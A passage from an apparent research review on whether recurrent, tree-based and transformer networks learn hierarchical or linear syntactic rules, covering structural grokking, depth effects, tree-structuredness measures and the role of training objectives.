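where h̃<sub>t</sub> is the new information. Because the two weights add up to 1, the result is an average of two numbers between −1 and 1 and can never leave that range. McCoy and colleagues call this squashing.

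An LSTM can count, but a GRU can do so only within narrow limits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained both to recognize strings of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, with up to 100 of each in training. The LSTM remained correct up to 256 of each, and some of the values in its cell state rose and fell as a counter would. The GRU made mistakes even within the range of its training data, accepting strings with one extra *b* when there were more than 38 *a*'s.

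Counting words tracks their positions, so a network that counts easily might learn a rule about word order more easily. To test this, McCoy and colleagues bounded an LSTM's cell state, which makes counting harder, by dividing the input and forget gates by their sum. They also removed the bound from a GRU by giving it a separate gate for new information. Both networks had location-based attention. Adding the bound raised the LSTM's first-word accuracy from 5% to 43%, and removing it lowered the GRU's from 78% to 54%.

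Both changes went in the predicted direction, but the bound is only part of the explanation. When both units had the bound, the GRU was still 35 points ahead. The GRU without attention also has the bound, but its first-word accuracy was 1%.

The experiment shows that bounded states make MOVE-MAIN more likely in these networks, but not that they do so by making counting harder. Finding the first auxiliary doesn't require counting words, since the network only has to store whether an auxiliary has already appeared. The sentences are also short, and Weiss and colleagues note that a GRU can learn to count up to a limit seen in training. Removing the bound raised the GRU's accuracy on ordinary test sentences from 77% to 99%, so the version more likely to follow MOVE-MAIN had learned the task less well.

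### Networks built around trees

McCoy and colleagues then tested networks designed for hierarchical structure. One of these, the Ordered Neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM), infers the structure on its own. Its cell state is an ordered list of numbers, and whenever the network changes one number, it must change every earlier number at least as much. Numbers near the end therefore tend to last longest and can hold information about a long phrase, while those near the start change with the short phrases inside it. The designers intended a rough syntax tree to emerge from this ordering.

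The ON-LSTM got 93% of ordinary test questions exactly right, but its first-word accuracy on the generalization set was 5%, no better than that of an ordinary LSTM with location-based attention. Its main-verb accuracy on tense was also 5%. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, who found that ON-LSTMs recover sentence structure hardly better than ordinary LSTMs do and attributed the design's earlier reputation largely to the method of analysis.

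A later attempt with transformers was also disappointing. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, compared Tree Transformers, which are designed to use tree structure, with ordinary transformers on tests that required a hierarchical generalization. The pretrained Tree Transformers did only slightly better than the ordinary ones.

The other design, the Tree-GRU, receives the correct syntax tree from the experimenter. Its encoder follows this tree instead of reading from left to right. For "my yak does giggle", it combines the vectors for "my" and "yak" into one for the subject, and those for "does" and "giggle" into one for the verb phrase. It then combines these two into a vector for the sentence, and adds the full stop and the instruction QUEST in the same way. The final vector, at the root of the tree, represents the whole input.

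The decoder works in the opposite direction. It starts with the root vector and splits it into two vectors, one for each branch, and continues until each vector corresponds to a single word. The tree it follows for the question looks like this:

```
does my yak giggle ?
├── does my yak giggle
│   ├── does
│   └── my yak giggle
│       ├── my yak
│       │   ├── my
│       │   └── yak
│       └── giggle
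└── ?
```

However long the subject is, the main auxiliary stays the same number of steps from the root, in the statement and in the question.

McCoy and colleagues tested tree-based encoders and decoders separately and together, all without attention, to see which part mattered.

| Encoder | Decoder | In-distribution test | First-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Sequential | 96% | 13% |
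| Sequential | Tree | 0% | 90% |
| Tree | Tree | 96% | 99% |

Both networks with a tree-based decoder preferred MOVE-MAIN, but the network with only a tree-based encoder did not. The network that combined a tree-based decoder with a sequential encoder failed on ordinary sentences, so its 90% result is hard to interpret. It mostly confused words of the same kind, such as "my" and "your", and McCoy and colleagues had no explanation for this.

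The fully tree-based network, Tree/Tree, was the only one that learned the task and strongly preferred the hierarchical rule. Its full-sentence accuracy on the generalization set was 69%, and no other design scored well above zero. On tense it reached 94% main-verb accuracy, so it was the only network to pass the two-task test. The same design learned the linear rules just as well when the training data required them, so the trees didn't force this result.

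The tree-based decoder has a large advantage, though, because the network's computation follows the correct parse of the output as well as the input, as DuSell and Cotterell point out. A decoder that follows a given tree can't stop early, a common error in other networks. The tree of the correct question also has a place for an auxiliary inside the relative clause and none next to the main verb, whereas the tree of a MOVE-FIRST question would have the reverse. Some of the 99%, and probably more of the 69%, may come from information about the answer that no sequential network received.

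### Brackets and wrong trees

The Tree/Tree network differs from a sequential one in that it computes along a tree and has access to the correct parse. Two control experiments test these differences separately, each again with 100 copies per task.

McCoy and colleagues gave a sequential GRU the parse without the tree-shaped computation by adding brackets to its training sentences. "My yak does giggle . QUEST" became "[ [ [ my yak ] [ does giggle ] ] . ] QUEST", and the target question had brackets too. They also retrained the Tree/Tree network on uniformly right-branching trees, which kept the tree-shaped computation but removed the correct parse. In these trees, each word combines with everything that follows it, so "my" joins "yak does giggle" and "my yak" is not a phrase.

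| Network | Structure provided | First-word accuracy | Main-verb accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential GRU | None | 1% | 4% |
| Sequential GRU | Correct parse, as brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree/Tree | Right-branching trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree/Tree | Correct parse | 99% | 94% |

The result for right-branching trees rules out the explanation that tree-shaped networks learn hierarchical rules rather than linear ones whatever their trees look like. But right-branching trees are the incorrect trees closest to a sequence. A network that combines each word with everything after it in effect processes the sentence backwards, one word at a time, so it isn't surprising that it behaves like a sequential network. Trees that group words wrongly in a less regular way would have been a harder test.

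The bracket experiment shows that parse information does not always lead a network to learn the hierarchical rule. The brackets marked where every phrase began and ended, but the network still favored the linear rule on both tasks. The brackets did help on questions, raising the score from 1% to 35%, and that result is harder to dismiss than the 0% on tense.

The GRU may also have been a poor choice for this control. To use brackets, a network has to keep track of how many are open, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier researchers who fed bracketed sentences to recurrent networks used LSTMs rather than GRUs. McCoy and colleagues chose the GRU because the Tree/Tree network was built from GRUs without attention, which makes the comparison fair. But the brackets also made the sentences much longer, and without attention the GRU had to fit the whole sequence into one vector.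 An LSTM, or a GRU with attention, might have made better use of the same information.

### Does the correct tree have to be built in?

From these results McCoy and colleagues concluded that hierarchical generalization like that of humans requires syntactic structure in the architecture itself, at least for a learner that has only text. The tree has to guide the network's computation, and it has to be the correct tree. In 2018, they had suggested that cues in the language and the general biases of a network might be enough. By 2020, after none of the sequential networks had preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks, they thought that such an explanation wouldn't work for children either. (Training one network on both tasks at once, with one of them unambiguous, mostly made little difference.)

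This doesn't mean that children must be born knowing particular trees. McCoy and colleagues suggest that children could first work out the phrases of their language from intonation or meaning, then rely on those phrases when they learn to form questions. They concede that their networks had neither source, and that more general biases might succeed with data closer to what a child hears.

Later studies have challenged the conclusion. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the 2020 networks were trained only to produce the output sentence. Transformers that also learned to predict each word of the input came to prefer the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense, without any parse trees. DuSell and Cotterell gave a transformer a stack, a form of memory suited to nested phrases. Trained without parses, this model gave the complete MOVE-MAIN question an average probability of 32%. It still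 preferred the linear rule on their version of the tense task, so it wouldn't have met the standard McCoy and colleagues set in 2020.

Both challenges come from experiments on transformers. When DuSell and Cotterell trained SRNs and LSTMs to predict every word, with and without stacks, none of them learned even the ordinary test sentences well enough to show which rule they had learned. It therefore remains unclear whether a recurrent network can learn the hierarchical rule on both tasks without parse trees.

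## Do longer training and depth lead transformers to the hierarchical rule?

Transformers did worse than recurrent networks when Petty and Frank first compared the two on these tasks in 2021. Their transformers were small encoder-decoder networks with three layers and vectors of 128 numbers. Petty and Frank trained ten copies of this design and ten of each of several GRU and LSTM designs, with and without attention. Training ran for at most 100 passes through the data, ending sooner if results on ordinary validation examples stopped improving.

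On the withheld questions, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, the lowest of any design, and the ten copies hardly differed. One of the GRUs reached 32.9%. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made no difference. The transformers had learned the task, since they formed ordinary questions very well, but on the withheld ones they nearly always moved the first auxiliary. On tense reinflection they followed AGREE-RECENT, as the recurrent networks did.

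Petty and Frank also added two tasks. In the first, the network negates a sentence by putting "not" before the main verb, so "the bird will sing" becomes "the bird will not sing". In training, the sentences to negate could end with a subordinate clause ("the bird will sing because the cat will swim") but never begin with one. The test sentences begin with one. For "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", the hierarchical rule puts "not" before "sing", and the linear rule puts it before "swim", the first verb. Every network, recurrent or transformer, scored close to zero and mostly followed the linear rule.

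In the second new task, the network translates a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning, so "Alice sees Bob" becomes SEE(ALICE, BOB). In "the boy by the king sees himself", the boy sees the boy, but a network that links "himself" to the nearest noun before the verb will answer that the boy sees the king. The training data had subjects like "the boy by the king" and objects like "himself", but never both in one sentence. Most transformers and GRUs made the linear error. LSTMs without attention, an older and simpler design than the transformer, did best, with a median of 65.8% hierarchical answers.

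Petty and Frank concluded that transformers generalize linearly. They found no evidence that the architecture has a useful bias towards structure, so they credited large transformers' grammatical ability mainly to their training text.

### Training past the plateau

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that ordinary transformers do learn the hierarchical rule if trained long enough. They used decoder-only transformers, which read the statement and produce the question with a single stack of layers and learn to predict each word from the words before it. The networks had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers. They trained ten copies at each depth, with different random seeds, for 300,000 steps regardless of validation results.

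The learning curve for questions has three parts:

1. The training error falls quickly and is flat by about 10,000 steps. Accuracy on the in-distribution validation set levels off a little later, close to 100%.
2. First-word accuracy on the generalization set is still low at this point. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the network had learned MOVE-FIRST.
3. Accuracy on the generalization set then climbs over many thousands of steps, although nothing visible is happening on the ordinary examples.

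Murty and colleagues call the late rise structural grokking. They report average accuracy at the best depth as upper bounds. On questions, it was below 40% when early stopping would have ended training, and it later rose to just below 90%. On tense, it rose from below 50% to below 80%. Some copies of the model were nearly perfect by the end.

The same late rise appeared on a third task that involves no English. The network reads strings of nested brackets, such as "([])", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. It must supply the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket is at least ten symbols back. The test strings have patterns of opening and closing that never occurred in training.

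Training for 300,000 steps was long only compared with the time the networks took to master ordinary examples. Each step used eight examples, so the full run amounts to 24 passes through the 100,000 training examples, well under Petty and Frank's maximum of 100. At 10,000 steps, where the error flattens, the network has trained on 80,000 examples, less than one full pass.

### Why validation data can't reveal the change

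Early stopping fails here because the hierarchical and linear rules both fit the validation set perfectly, so a network could switch completely from one to the other without changing any of its answers there. In most of machine learning, it makes sense to stop once a network no longer improves on new examples, because further training wastes computing time and may lead the network to memorize its training data.

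Stopping when accuracy on the generalization set peaks would use the test answers to pick the moment most favorable to the hierarchical rule. The remaining option is to fix the length of training in advance, as Murty and colleagues did, but that length is somewhat arbitrary. A network that follows MOVE-FIRST at step 10,000 and MOVE-MAIN at step 300,000 has no single preference throughout training. McCoy and colleagues (2020) also stopped training their recurrent networks when validation results levelled off, so the same doubt applies to those networks in principle.

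Murty and colleagues' early and late scores come from the same networks, so only the amount of training differs between them. Petty and Frank's networks also differed from these in having an encoder, smaller vectors and a different training algorithm, and they learned to predict only the output. Murty and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show that more training would have changed Petty and Frank's result. Ahuja and colleagues instead attribute the conflict between the two studies' results to the training objective.

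It's also puzzling that the networks change at all once the training error is flat. Murty and colleagues found no slow decrease in the error that could explain the late improvement. Ahuja and colleagues' results count against another explanation, that the hierarchical rule takes a long time to learn because it is hard for a transformer to represent. When they added 10,000 examples that only the hierarchical rule fits, their network generalized perfectly within a few thousand steps. They say the reason for the delay on ambiguous data is still unclear, but the later paper *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) attributes it to competition between different kinds of training sentence.

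### How structural grokking differs from classic grokking

The name comes from work by Power and colleagues (2022), who found that small transformers trained on arithmetic could get every training example right while failing on new ones, then learn to solve the new ones much later. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) shows the effect with division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. Memorizing the training examples doesn't give a network the rest of the division table, so a network that later gets the rest right must have learned some general method.

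The late rise looks similar in both cases, but the starting points differ.

| | Classic grokking | Structural grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Where accuracy rises late | New examples of the same kinds as in training | Examples of a withheld kind |
| Accuracy on new examples of the training kinds before the rise | Low | Close to 100% |
| What the network does before the rise | Recalls memorized answers | Applies the linear rule |
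| Whether ordinary validation data reveal the change | Yes | No |

Qin and colleagues describe Murty and colleagues' result as a shift from one general rule to another. This fits the evidence better than Murty and colleagues' own description, a shift from memorization to generalization. A network that had only memorized questions would do badly on new ones of the same kind, and these networks did well. The training error had also flattened during the first pass through the data, when every example was new to the network and memorizing earlier ones couldn't have helped.

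According to Qin and colleagues, a network that follows neither rule and guesses among the four auxiliaries gets the first word right about 25% of the time. In their runs on the original question data, accuracy on the withheld questions in the generalization set was 0% when the training error levelled off. To be wrong every time, a network has to choose the other auxiliary consistently.

### The inverted U in depth

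For each number of layers, Murty and colleagues counted how many of the ten copies passed 80% accuracy on the generalization set at some point in training. On both questions and tense, most copies passed at an intermediate depth, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Ahuja and colleagues later followed this study in using six layers for questions and four for tense.

Murty and colleagues suggest that depth, along with early stopping, helps explain the earlier failures. Petty and Frank's transformers had three layers, and those of Mueller and colleagues (2022) had either one to three layers or twelve, so all would fall near one end of the curve or the other.

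Networks of all depths ended with about the same training error. The shallow and deep networks had therefore learned the training data about as well as the successful ones, so poor training does not explain their failure.

The curve has other possible explanations, though. The vectors had the same length at every depth, so deeper networks were also larger. Ahuja and colleagues count 12 million weights in a similar network with four layers and 18 million in one with six. The decline at greater depths could therefore be an effect of size. Deeper networks may also take longer to change their rule. A ten-layer network that would have changed at step 500,000 counts as a failure when training stops at 300,000.

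Ten copies per depth is also a small sample. If six of ten succeed at one depth and three of ten at another, chance could easily produce the difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation when most copies succeed at one depth and none do at another, so the results support the claim that two layers are too few better than they support any claim about the exact best depth.

Under the 80% threshold, a network that scores 75% and one that scores 0% both count as failures, although the first usually picks the right auxiliary and the second always follows MOVE-FIRST.

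### Measuring how tree-like a network is

Murty and colleagues then looked for a property inside the networks that would distinguish the best depth from the others. They wanted to know whether successful transformers compute in a tree-like way, because only the fully tree-based network had passed both of McCoy and colleagues' tests. To find out, they used a method from Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*.

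A network that works strictly from the bottom of a tree upwards builds its vector for "my yak" from those two words alone, so the vector is the same in every sentence that contains the phrase. A transformer's vectors for "my" and "yak" can also take in information from elsewhere in the sentence, and the method measures how much they do.

A span *p* is any run of neighbouring words in a sentence *S*. For each span, the method first combines the transformer's vectors for the words in *p* into a single vector v<sub>p</sub>. It then runs the transformer again with a mask that prevents those words from attending to anything outside the span, at least from a chosen layer onwards, and gets a second vector ṽ<sub>p</sub>. The distance d(v<sub>p</sub>, ṽ<sub>p</sub>) is zero if the surrounding words made no difference to the span's vector.

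A binary tree *T* over the sentence consists of a set of spans, and its total is the sum of their distances:

SCI(*S*, *T*) = Σ<sub>p ∈ T</sub> d(v<sub>p</sub>, ṽ<sub>p</sub>)

SCI stands for span contextual invariance. Despite the name, a lower value means that the vectors depend less on context. The tree with the lowest total is the transformer's tree projection, written T̂(*S*), which a search procedure finds approximately. Murty and colleagues prove that some tree-structured network approximates the transformer with an error no greater than this lowest total.

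The tree-structuredness score compares this best tree with an average one:

t<sub>score</sub> = (1 / |*D*|) Σ<sub>S ∈ D</sub> ( E<sub>T</sub>[SCI(*S*, *T*)] − SCI(*S*, T̂(*S*)) )

where *D* is a set of sentences and E<sub>T</sub> is the average over all possible binary trees, each counted equally.

The sentence "my yak swam" has only two binary trees, one grouping "my yak" and the other grouping "yak swam". The single words and the whole sentence belong to both trees, so their distances cancel out of the score. If the distance is 0.1 for "my yak" and 0.5 for "yak swam", the average tree contributes 0.3 and the best tree 0.1, and subtracting gives a score of 0.2. If both distances were 0.1, the score would be zero, since neither grouping would fit the transformer better. The subtraction matters because a network that ignored context completely would have a distance of zero for every span,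 so every tree would fit it perfectly.

A separate measure compares the tree projection with the correct syntax tree. It is high when most phrases in the projection are also in the correct tree, and vice versa.

In the 2022 study, seven of eight transformer encoders became more tree-like as they trained on tasks such as translating sentences into logical formulas. On two of the three datasets, the tree measures predicted performance on new combinations of words better than ordinary test accuracy did. But encoders trained only to fill in masked words did not move closer to the correct trees. This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, in which networks did move closer to the correct trees, but those networks were trained to predict the next word and on different data.

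### Does the score pick out the best depth?

Murty and colleagues compared the tree-structuredness score with two other properties that earlier work had linked to grokking or to linguistic structure. One is the weight norm, the overall size of a network's weights, which they divided by the number of layers so that deeper networks wouldn't score higher just for having more layers. The other is attention sparsity, which is high when each word attends to only a few others.

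The 2023 study measured weight norm, attention sparsity and tree-structuredness every 3,000 steps in the shallowest network, the best one, and the deepest one that had at least one successful copy. Weight norm and attention sparsity grew during training in every network, successful or not, and neither was highest at the best depth. (According to the study's introduction, both increase with depth, but according to its results section, both are largest in the shallow networks.) On both tasks, only the tree-structuredness score was highest at the depth that generalized best.

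This evidence is suggestive but limited. With three depths, a property unrelated to generalization would be highest at the best depth one time in three on one task, and one time in nine on both. Murty and colleagues also tried three properties, which makes a chance match more likely. A harder test would compare copies of the same depth and size to see whether the ones that learn MOVE-MAIN have higher scores than the ones that don't.

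At every depth, including those where the transformers failed to learn the hierarchical rule, the trees recovered from the models (their tree projections) came closer to correct syntax as training went on. Some matched or beat a baseline of right-branching trees. So a transformer whose computation is best described by the correct tree can still move the wrong auxiliary.

This result may be compatible with the experiments on tree-based networks, where the correct trees made nearly all the difference, because a tree-based network has to compute along its tree. A transformer's tree projection is only the closest fit, and the network may depart from it a good deal. The score measures how much better that tree fits than others, so a transformer may need to keep close to the correct tree before it uses the tree to form questions. Murty and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, noting that all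 the networks found good trees but only the most tree-like generalized well.

Another possibility is that the networks learn phrases for other purposes and don't use them to choose an auxiliary. They also have to predict the words of the statements and copy sentences with relative clauses on the subject, and knowing which words form a phrase helps with both. Similarly, in the 2018 experiments with recurrent networks, a classifier could recover the main auxiliary from networks that then moved the first one instead. Under this explanation, the score shows how well a network represents phrases, and some other difference between depths determines which rule it applies. The published comparison can't show which explanation is right, because it didn't include an experiment that changed a network's tree-likeness while holding everything else fixed.

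Ahuja and colleagues used the tree-structuredness score for a different purpose, to check a suspiciously high accuracy. An encoder-decoder transformer chose the main verb correctly most of the time on the tense task, although such designs usually learn linear rules. The researchers noticed that the first noun in these sentences is always the subject, so a network could get every main verb right with the linear rule "agree with the first noun", which also fits the training data. The encoder-decoder transformer's score stayed low throughout training, while that of a decoder-only transformer rose. Simple classifiers could recover each word's grammatical category 99% of the time from the decoder-only transformer, but only 50% of the time from the encoder-decoder.

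The same doubt applies to Murty and colleagues' tense results, though not to the question results, because main-verb accuracy doesn't distinguish AGREE-SUBJECT from "agree with the first noun". The rising score suggests that their networks learned AGREE-SUBJECT, but only if the score measures what it is supposed to.

### What the averages hide

Murty and colleagues' main curves average over seeds, so they can't show whether individual networks improve gradually or suddenly. An average that climbs smoothly from 40% to 90% could come from ten networks that all improve gradually, or from ten that jump from 0% to 100% at different times.

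Qin and colleagues looked at individual runs of six-layer decoder-only transformers, using dozens of seeds on the original question data. These runs also showed the delay, but in many of them, accuracy on the generalization set swung widely after falling to 0%. Some were still unstable at the end of training, even though the learning rate had been falling throughout. On ordinary examples, the same networks were stable and nearly identical.

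This affects how to read the inverted U. Murty and colleagues counted a copy as successful if it ever passed 80%, so a copy that reached 85% and then fell back would count. Copies at depths where accuracy swings more would have more chances to pass the threshold. Final scores have a related weakness, because an unstable copy's score depends on when training stops.

*Are UFOs Real?* cites work by Nanda and colleagues on classic grokking, in which a transformer's accuracy seemed to jump even though its internal representations had been developing gradually. In structural grokking, the average tree-structuredness score also rises gradually, but individual copies of the model differ so much that the average may describe few of them.

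### Attempts to repeat the results

Ahuja and colleagues replicated the late rise in generalization accuracy in decoder-only transformers on all five of their tasks, with five seeds per task. One task was question formation in German, so the effect isn't limited to English, which Murty and colleagues' evidence couldn't rule out. On English questions and on tense, final accuracy on the generalization set averaged about 75%. Some runs reached 100%, and others ended well below that.

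The depth effect has less support. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It trained decoder-only transformers of three to six layers on questions, with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many steps as Murty and colleagues used. In the data for its depth comparison, 90% of the sentences to copy had a relative clause on the subject. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% on the generalization set, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100%, but some scored 0%.

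This confirms that six-layer networks are more likely than three-layer ones to follow MOVE-MAIN consistently. It also suggests that shallow networks can fail to learn MOVE-MAIN without learning MOVE-FIRST instead. The three-layer networks applied neither rule consistently, and Zhao and colleagues think they lacked the capacity for either. Nearly all of them would count as failures under the 80% criterion, which would make the left side of the inverted U look steeper than average scores would.

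Zhao and colleagues didn't train anything deeper than six layers on this task, so they didn't test the right side of the curve, where more depth is supposed to hurt. But another of their experiments shows how such a fall could happen. They trained 250 copies of a network at each size to count from one number to another, then tested them on longer sequences than any in training. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful copies kept improving, and the dip came entirely from a drop in how many copies succeeded. Murty and colleagues' curve also shows how many networks succeed, so the deeper ones may apply the hierarchical rule just as well when they learn it, but learn it less often.

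Some evidence points against a general penalty for depth. Ahuja and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 16 on English questions for several other training objectives. In one of these, a decoder-only transformer still reads the statement but is trained only on its predictions for the output. It did best at 12 layers, more than any network in Murty and colleagues' study had, with an average of 60% and three of five copies perfect. The objective is different and five copies are few, but if depth were harmful in itself, it should have harmed these networks too. Ahuja and colleagues didn't vary depth on questions for the ordinary objective, and they describe the failure of deeper networks as unexplored in their setting.

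Work on classic grokking found a different pattern, in which the middle depth did worst. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained simple networks without attention at three depths, with five seeds each. Four of the five networks grokked at two layers, none at four and three at eight. However, the eight-layer networks also had extra components that stabilize training, so depth wasn't the only difference, and the study concludes that the effect of depth depends on how stable training is. One two-layer network took 212,000 steps to grok, compared with an average of 72,000, so a deep network that hasn't grokked after a fixed number of steps may just need more training.

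Nobody has yet published a test of the right side of the inverted U on these tasks that uses many seeds, trains the deeper networks for longer, and controls separately for network size. All the networks in Murty and colleagues' study are also tiny by current standards, and the best depth for 100,000 artificial sentences with a small vocabulary may not be the best for other data or tasks.

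## Does the training objective determine the rule?

Petty and Frank trained their transformers to predict only the question, whereas Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word of the statement as well. The two studies therefore used different training objectives. A training objective specifies what a network has to predict and which of its mistakes count as errors, and it can differ even between networks trained on the same sentences. Ahuja and colleagues point out that earlier papers hadn't remarked on this difference, and they think it probably explains why the two studies disagree.

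### Which words count

Ahuja and colleagues write the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, "does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?", as one sequence of 21 symbols, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>21</sub>. The first 11 symbols are the statement, its full stop and the instruction QUEST, and the other 10 are the question and its question mark.

In language modelling, the network predicts each symbol from the ones before it. Training reduces the loss

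L = −Σ<sub>i=1</sub><sup>21</sup> log p(s<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>i−1</sub>)

where p is the probability that the network gives to the symbol that actually comes next. A symbol to which the network gave a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. The auxiliary at the front of the question, s<sub>12</sub>, accounts for just one of the 21 terms.

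The other four objectives count fewer predictions.

| Objective | What the network predicts in this example | Predictions that count |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every symbol of the statement and the question | 21 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Every symbol of the question | 10 |
| Prefix language modelling | Every symbol of the question | 10 |
| Classification | The auxiliary that should begin the question | 1 |
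| Cloze completion | The words missing from gaps in the question | 3 |

Sequence-to-sequence training and prefix language modelling have the same ten loss terms, from s<sub>12</sub> to s<sub>21</sub>, but use different networks. Sequence-to-sequence training uses an encoder for the statement and a decoder for the question, while prefix language modelling uses a single decoder for both, as ordinary language modelling does.

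In classification, the network reads the statement and chooses among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", without producing a question. For passives, it chooses the new subject from 26 nouns, and for tense it chooses the main verb from 18 forms.

In cloze completion, the network receives the statement and a question with gaps, such as "___ my walrus ___ move the dogs that ___ wait?" There is a gap wherever the question has an auxiliary or the statement had one. The correct answers for these gaps are "does", nothing and "do", so the network has to work out which auxiliary disappears as well as which one goes to the front.

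Predicting the statement could affect how a network forms questions because knowledge of sentence structure improves the predictions. Nearly every word of a question also appears in its statement, so a network can get most of the question right by copying. When it predicts the statement, it has nothing to copy and has to estimate what could come next. After "my walrus by the yaks", for example, the next auxiliary has to agree with "walrus", so a network that goes by the nearest noun will often be wrong.

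Ahuja and colleagues offer a more general version of this idea. MOVE-FIRST looks simpler than MOVE-MAIN if the only job is to pick an auxiliary, but a network that has to predict every word may do better to represent phrases, and then the hierarchical rule costs it little extra. (They went on to test this by comparing grammars for the training data.)

### Five objectives on five tasks

Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with each objective on English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and simple agreement. They left out two combinations of objective and task that made little sense: sequence-to-sequence training on simple agreement, which has no separate input and output, and cloze completion on passives, where the output differs from the input in too many places. For each remaining combination, they trained five models with different random seeds.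 Training lasted 300,000 steps, or 200,000 for simple agreement, which has half as many examples.

Nearly all the networks learned the ordinary examples almost perfectly, whatever their objective. On the generalization sets, only language modelling gave high accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, and close to 100% on German questions and passives. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense, and prefix language modelling did well on passives, but each did much worse on the other tasks. On every task, at least one of the five language models reached 100%. No network trained with another objective did, except in the two cases above.

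Ahuja and colleagues suspect that German questions were easier because the German sentences are more varied. They contain both infinitives and past participles, while the English ones contain only infinitives. This explanation would fit the 2018 finding that richer cues in the data helped recurrent networks choose the main auxiliary.

Each of these scores depends on only one word of the output, so a score near 100% on passives means that the networks almost always chose the right noun, but they may not have produced the rest of the sentence correctly.

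### The objective or the length of training?

DuSell and Cotterell group Ahuja and colleagues' result with Murty and colleagues' as cases where networks generalize hierarchically only if training continues long after validation results level off. On this reading, the objective is secondary, and earlier transformers failed because their training ended too soon.

Training length can't be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues trained the networks with the other objectives for just as long. On English questions, the encoder-decoder transformers still did not follow MOVE-MAIN after 24 passes through the data. If early stopping had been the only problem in Petty and Frank's experiment, these networks should have learned to follow the rule.

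But the objective can't be the whole explanation either, because the language models came to follow the hierarchical rule only late in training. A researcher who switched to language modelling but kept early stopping would probably still have concluded that transformers prefer the linear rule. In these experiments, consistent success required both the language modelling objective and long training.

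Petty and Frank credited the grammatical ability of large transformers mainly to their training text. But large language models also learn to predict every word of that text, so the training objective is another possible explanation. Petty and Frank's experiment couldn't show the objective's effect because all their networks had the same one.

### A second look at recurrent networks

The same doubt applies to McCoy and colleagues' 2020 recurrent networks, which they trained to predict only the output. Their GRU without attention chose the main auxiliary 1% of the time. In a longer preprint version of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs on English questions, some as language models and some with the sequence-to-sequence objective. Only the language models came to generalize hierarchically.

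McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner with only text needs built-in trees, but all the sequential networks that failed were trained with the same objective. At least on questions, a GRU without trees can apparently learn the hierarchical rule if it is also trained to predict the statement.

Longer training doesn't explain the change. McCoy and colleagues' networks could stop after 30,000 batches of five examples, or one and a half passes through the data. The new GRUs made 24 passes with either objective, and the ones that predicted only the output still failed.

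However, the experiment covers only one type of recurrent unit and one task, and it isn't in the journal version of the paper. A GRU trained on language modelling might still follow AGREE-RECENT on the tense task, since even the recurrent networks that preferred MOVE-MAIN followed it there in 2020.

### How sharp is the line between objectives?

The language models and sequence-to-sequence models differed in architecture as well as training loss. The encoder-decoder transformers had six layers in each half and 25 million weights, while the language models had a single stack of four or six layers and at most 18 million weights. An encoder also typically lets each word of the statement attend to the words after it. A language model can't allow this because those later words are what it is trained to predict.

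Prefix language modelling allows a cleaner comparison. Ahuja and colleagues mostly used a version with causal attention, in which each word attends only to itself and earlier words. This version differs from a language model only in that its training loss excludes predictions for the statement. With the standard settings, it did clearly worse than the language model on English questions, which is good evidence that the loss on the statement matters.

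They then tested whether the objectives that had failed would succeed with other settings. They tried the following values on English questions, changing one setting at a time and keeping the other two at their standard values.

| Setting | Values tried | Standard value |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16 | 6 |
| Attention heads per layer | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 8 |
| Length of each word's vector | 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 512 |

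(An attention head is one of several attention computations that a layer carries out side by side, each with its own weights.)

No setting raised another objective to language modelling's average of 76%. The closest was prefix language modelling with causal attention and 12 layers, at 60%. When Ahuja and colleagues repeated the test on German questions and passives, the same type of network matched language modelling at some depths.

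The gap between 76% and 60% is weak evidence of a difference between the objectives. Three of the five 12-layer networks generalized perfectly, so the other two must have scored close to zero to bring the average to 60%. One more success would have raised it to about 80%, above language modelling's. Zhao and colleagues also found that scores cluster at two levels when they trained language models on English questions with many more seeds. Averages over five networks are unreliable when scores cluster this way.

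Prefix language modelling could also have benefited from luck. The sweep covers 15 combinations of settings for each objective, and the best of 15 noisy averages will tend to be too high. Luck is a less likely explanation, though, because the prefix networks also did well on German questions and passives.

If these results hold up, some networks can learn the hierarchical rule without predicting the statement, though predicting it makes success more likely, or makes it possible in smaller networks. Ahuja and colleagues similarly conclude that computing the training loss only on the output may be enough in some cases, as long as the network generates the output word by word, but they leave the question open.

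The direction of attention also seems to matter. In the original form of prefix language modelling, the words of the statement can attend to each other in both directions. This version failed on English questions, German questions and passives, even though its loss has the same terms as the causal version's. Part of the apparent effect of the sequence-to-sequence objective could therefore come from the encoder's two-way attention. This explains the GRU results less well, because a standard GRU reads from left to right with either objective, and the gap between the objectives still appeared.

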